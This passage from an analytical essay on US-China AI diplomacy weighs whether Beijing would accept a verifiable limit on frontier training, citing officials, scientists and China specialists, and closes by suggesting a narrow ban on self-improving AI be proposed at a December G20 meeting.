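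Someone who doubts that AGI is near or decisive could have written most of these proposals. They deal mainly with common standards, poor countries' access to AI and a larger role for the United Nations. They mention keeping AI safe and under human control, but include no cap on training or ban on self-improving systems.

Washington has mostly seen them as a bid for influence. In its AI Action Plan, published three days before Li's speech, the Trump administration told American officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It has since asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that he also rejected "a globalist scheme of control".

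This suspicion has some basis. A rule against exclusive groups would count against American chip controls, and an organisation in Shanghai would give its host some influence over the agenda. But Washington objects to global rules in general, so it would also object to a global limit on frontier training that Beijing sincerely wanted. Trump opposed global regulation in Shenzhen on the day he met Xi, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), yet he was willing to discuss guardrails with one other country. An agreement between the two leading AI powers might therefore have better prospects than a global one.

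### Whether Beijing would accept a slowdown

The evidence that Beijing would refuse to join a slowdown is weaker than many people assume. The usual argument against an American slowdown relies on that assumption, holding that the United States can't stop because China won't. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made a version of this argument in September.

Washington has not publicly proposed a joint limit on frontier training, so Beijing has not publicly refused one. The American proposals in September concerned warnings and discussion. Trump had just dismissed calls for a slowdown at home, so he was unlikely to press Xi for one.

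Some prominent Chinese scientists want limits on AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and other Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In October 2025, Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed an international call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. They don't speak for the government, but Chinese officials take them seriously, and Yao is one of China's most respected computer scientists. American officials who say that nobody in China would consider a limit are ignoring them.

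Specialists on China tend to explain its position by conditions and incentives rather than a fixed refusal to slow down. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie scholar, sees a prisoner's dilemma. A country in that position might refuse to stop alone but still accept a limit it could verify. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, argued in Time in August 2025 that China takes AI safety seriously. He quoted Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. This is good evidence that Beijing would accept safety rules but weaker evidence that it would slow down, because Ding presents safety as a way to go faster.

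China's approach to chips also suggests that it will sometimes accept delay. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was trying to build its own, and that its chipmakers were probably many years behind. By his account, Beijing was giving up speed now for independence later. It might still refuse to slow down for an agreement with Washington, which would bring it no independence.

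A cap on the largest training runs would also leave much of Beijing's main AI policy intact. Beijing wants to bring AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, according to VandeHei, and many of those uses need reliable, cheap models more than the best ones. Caps as low as those in the draft treaty would interfere with that policy much more.

Some evidence points the other way. *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion without asking for a slowdown, and Chinese companies are working openly on self-improving AI. VandeHei thinks Beijing and Washington both believe that the country with the most powerful AI will dominate the coming decades. If he is right, China would want large concessions in return for accepting a freeze while it was behind. The Five-Year Plan he cites supports his account of adoption better than his claim about dominance, because in it the government sets goals for AI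 but doesn't say that a lead would be decisive.

American policy has just cut off Chinese companies' access to rented Nvidia chips, which makes Beijing less likely to agree to limits on AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Washington could test Beijing's willingness there by proposing a narrow, verifiable limit, such as a ban on AI that improves itself without human approval, instead of continuing to assume the answer.
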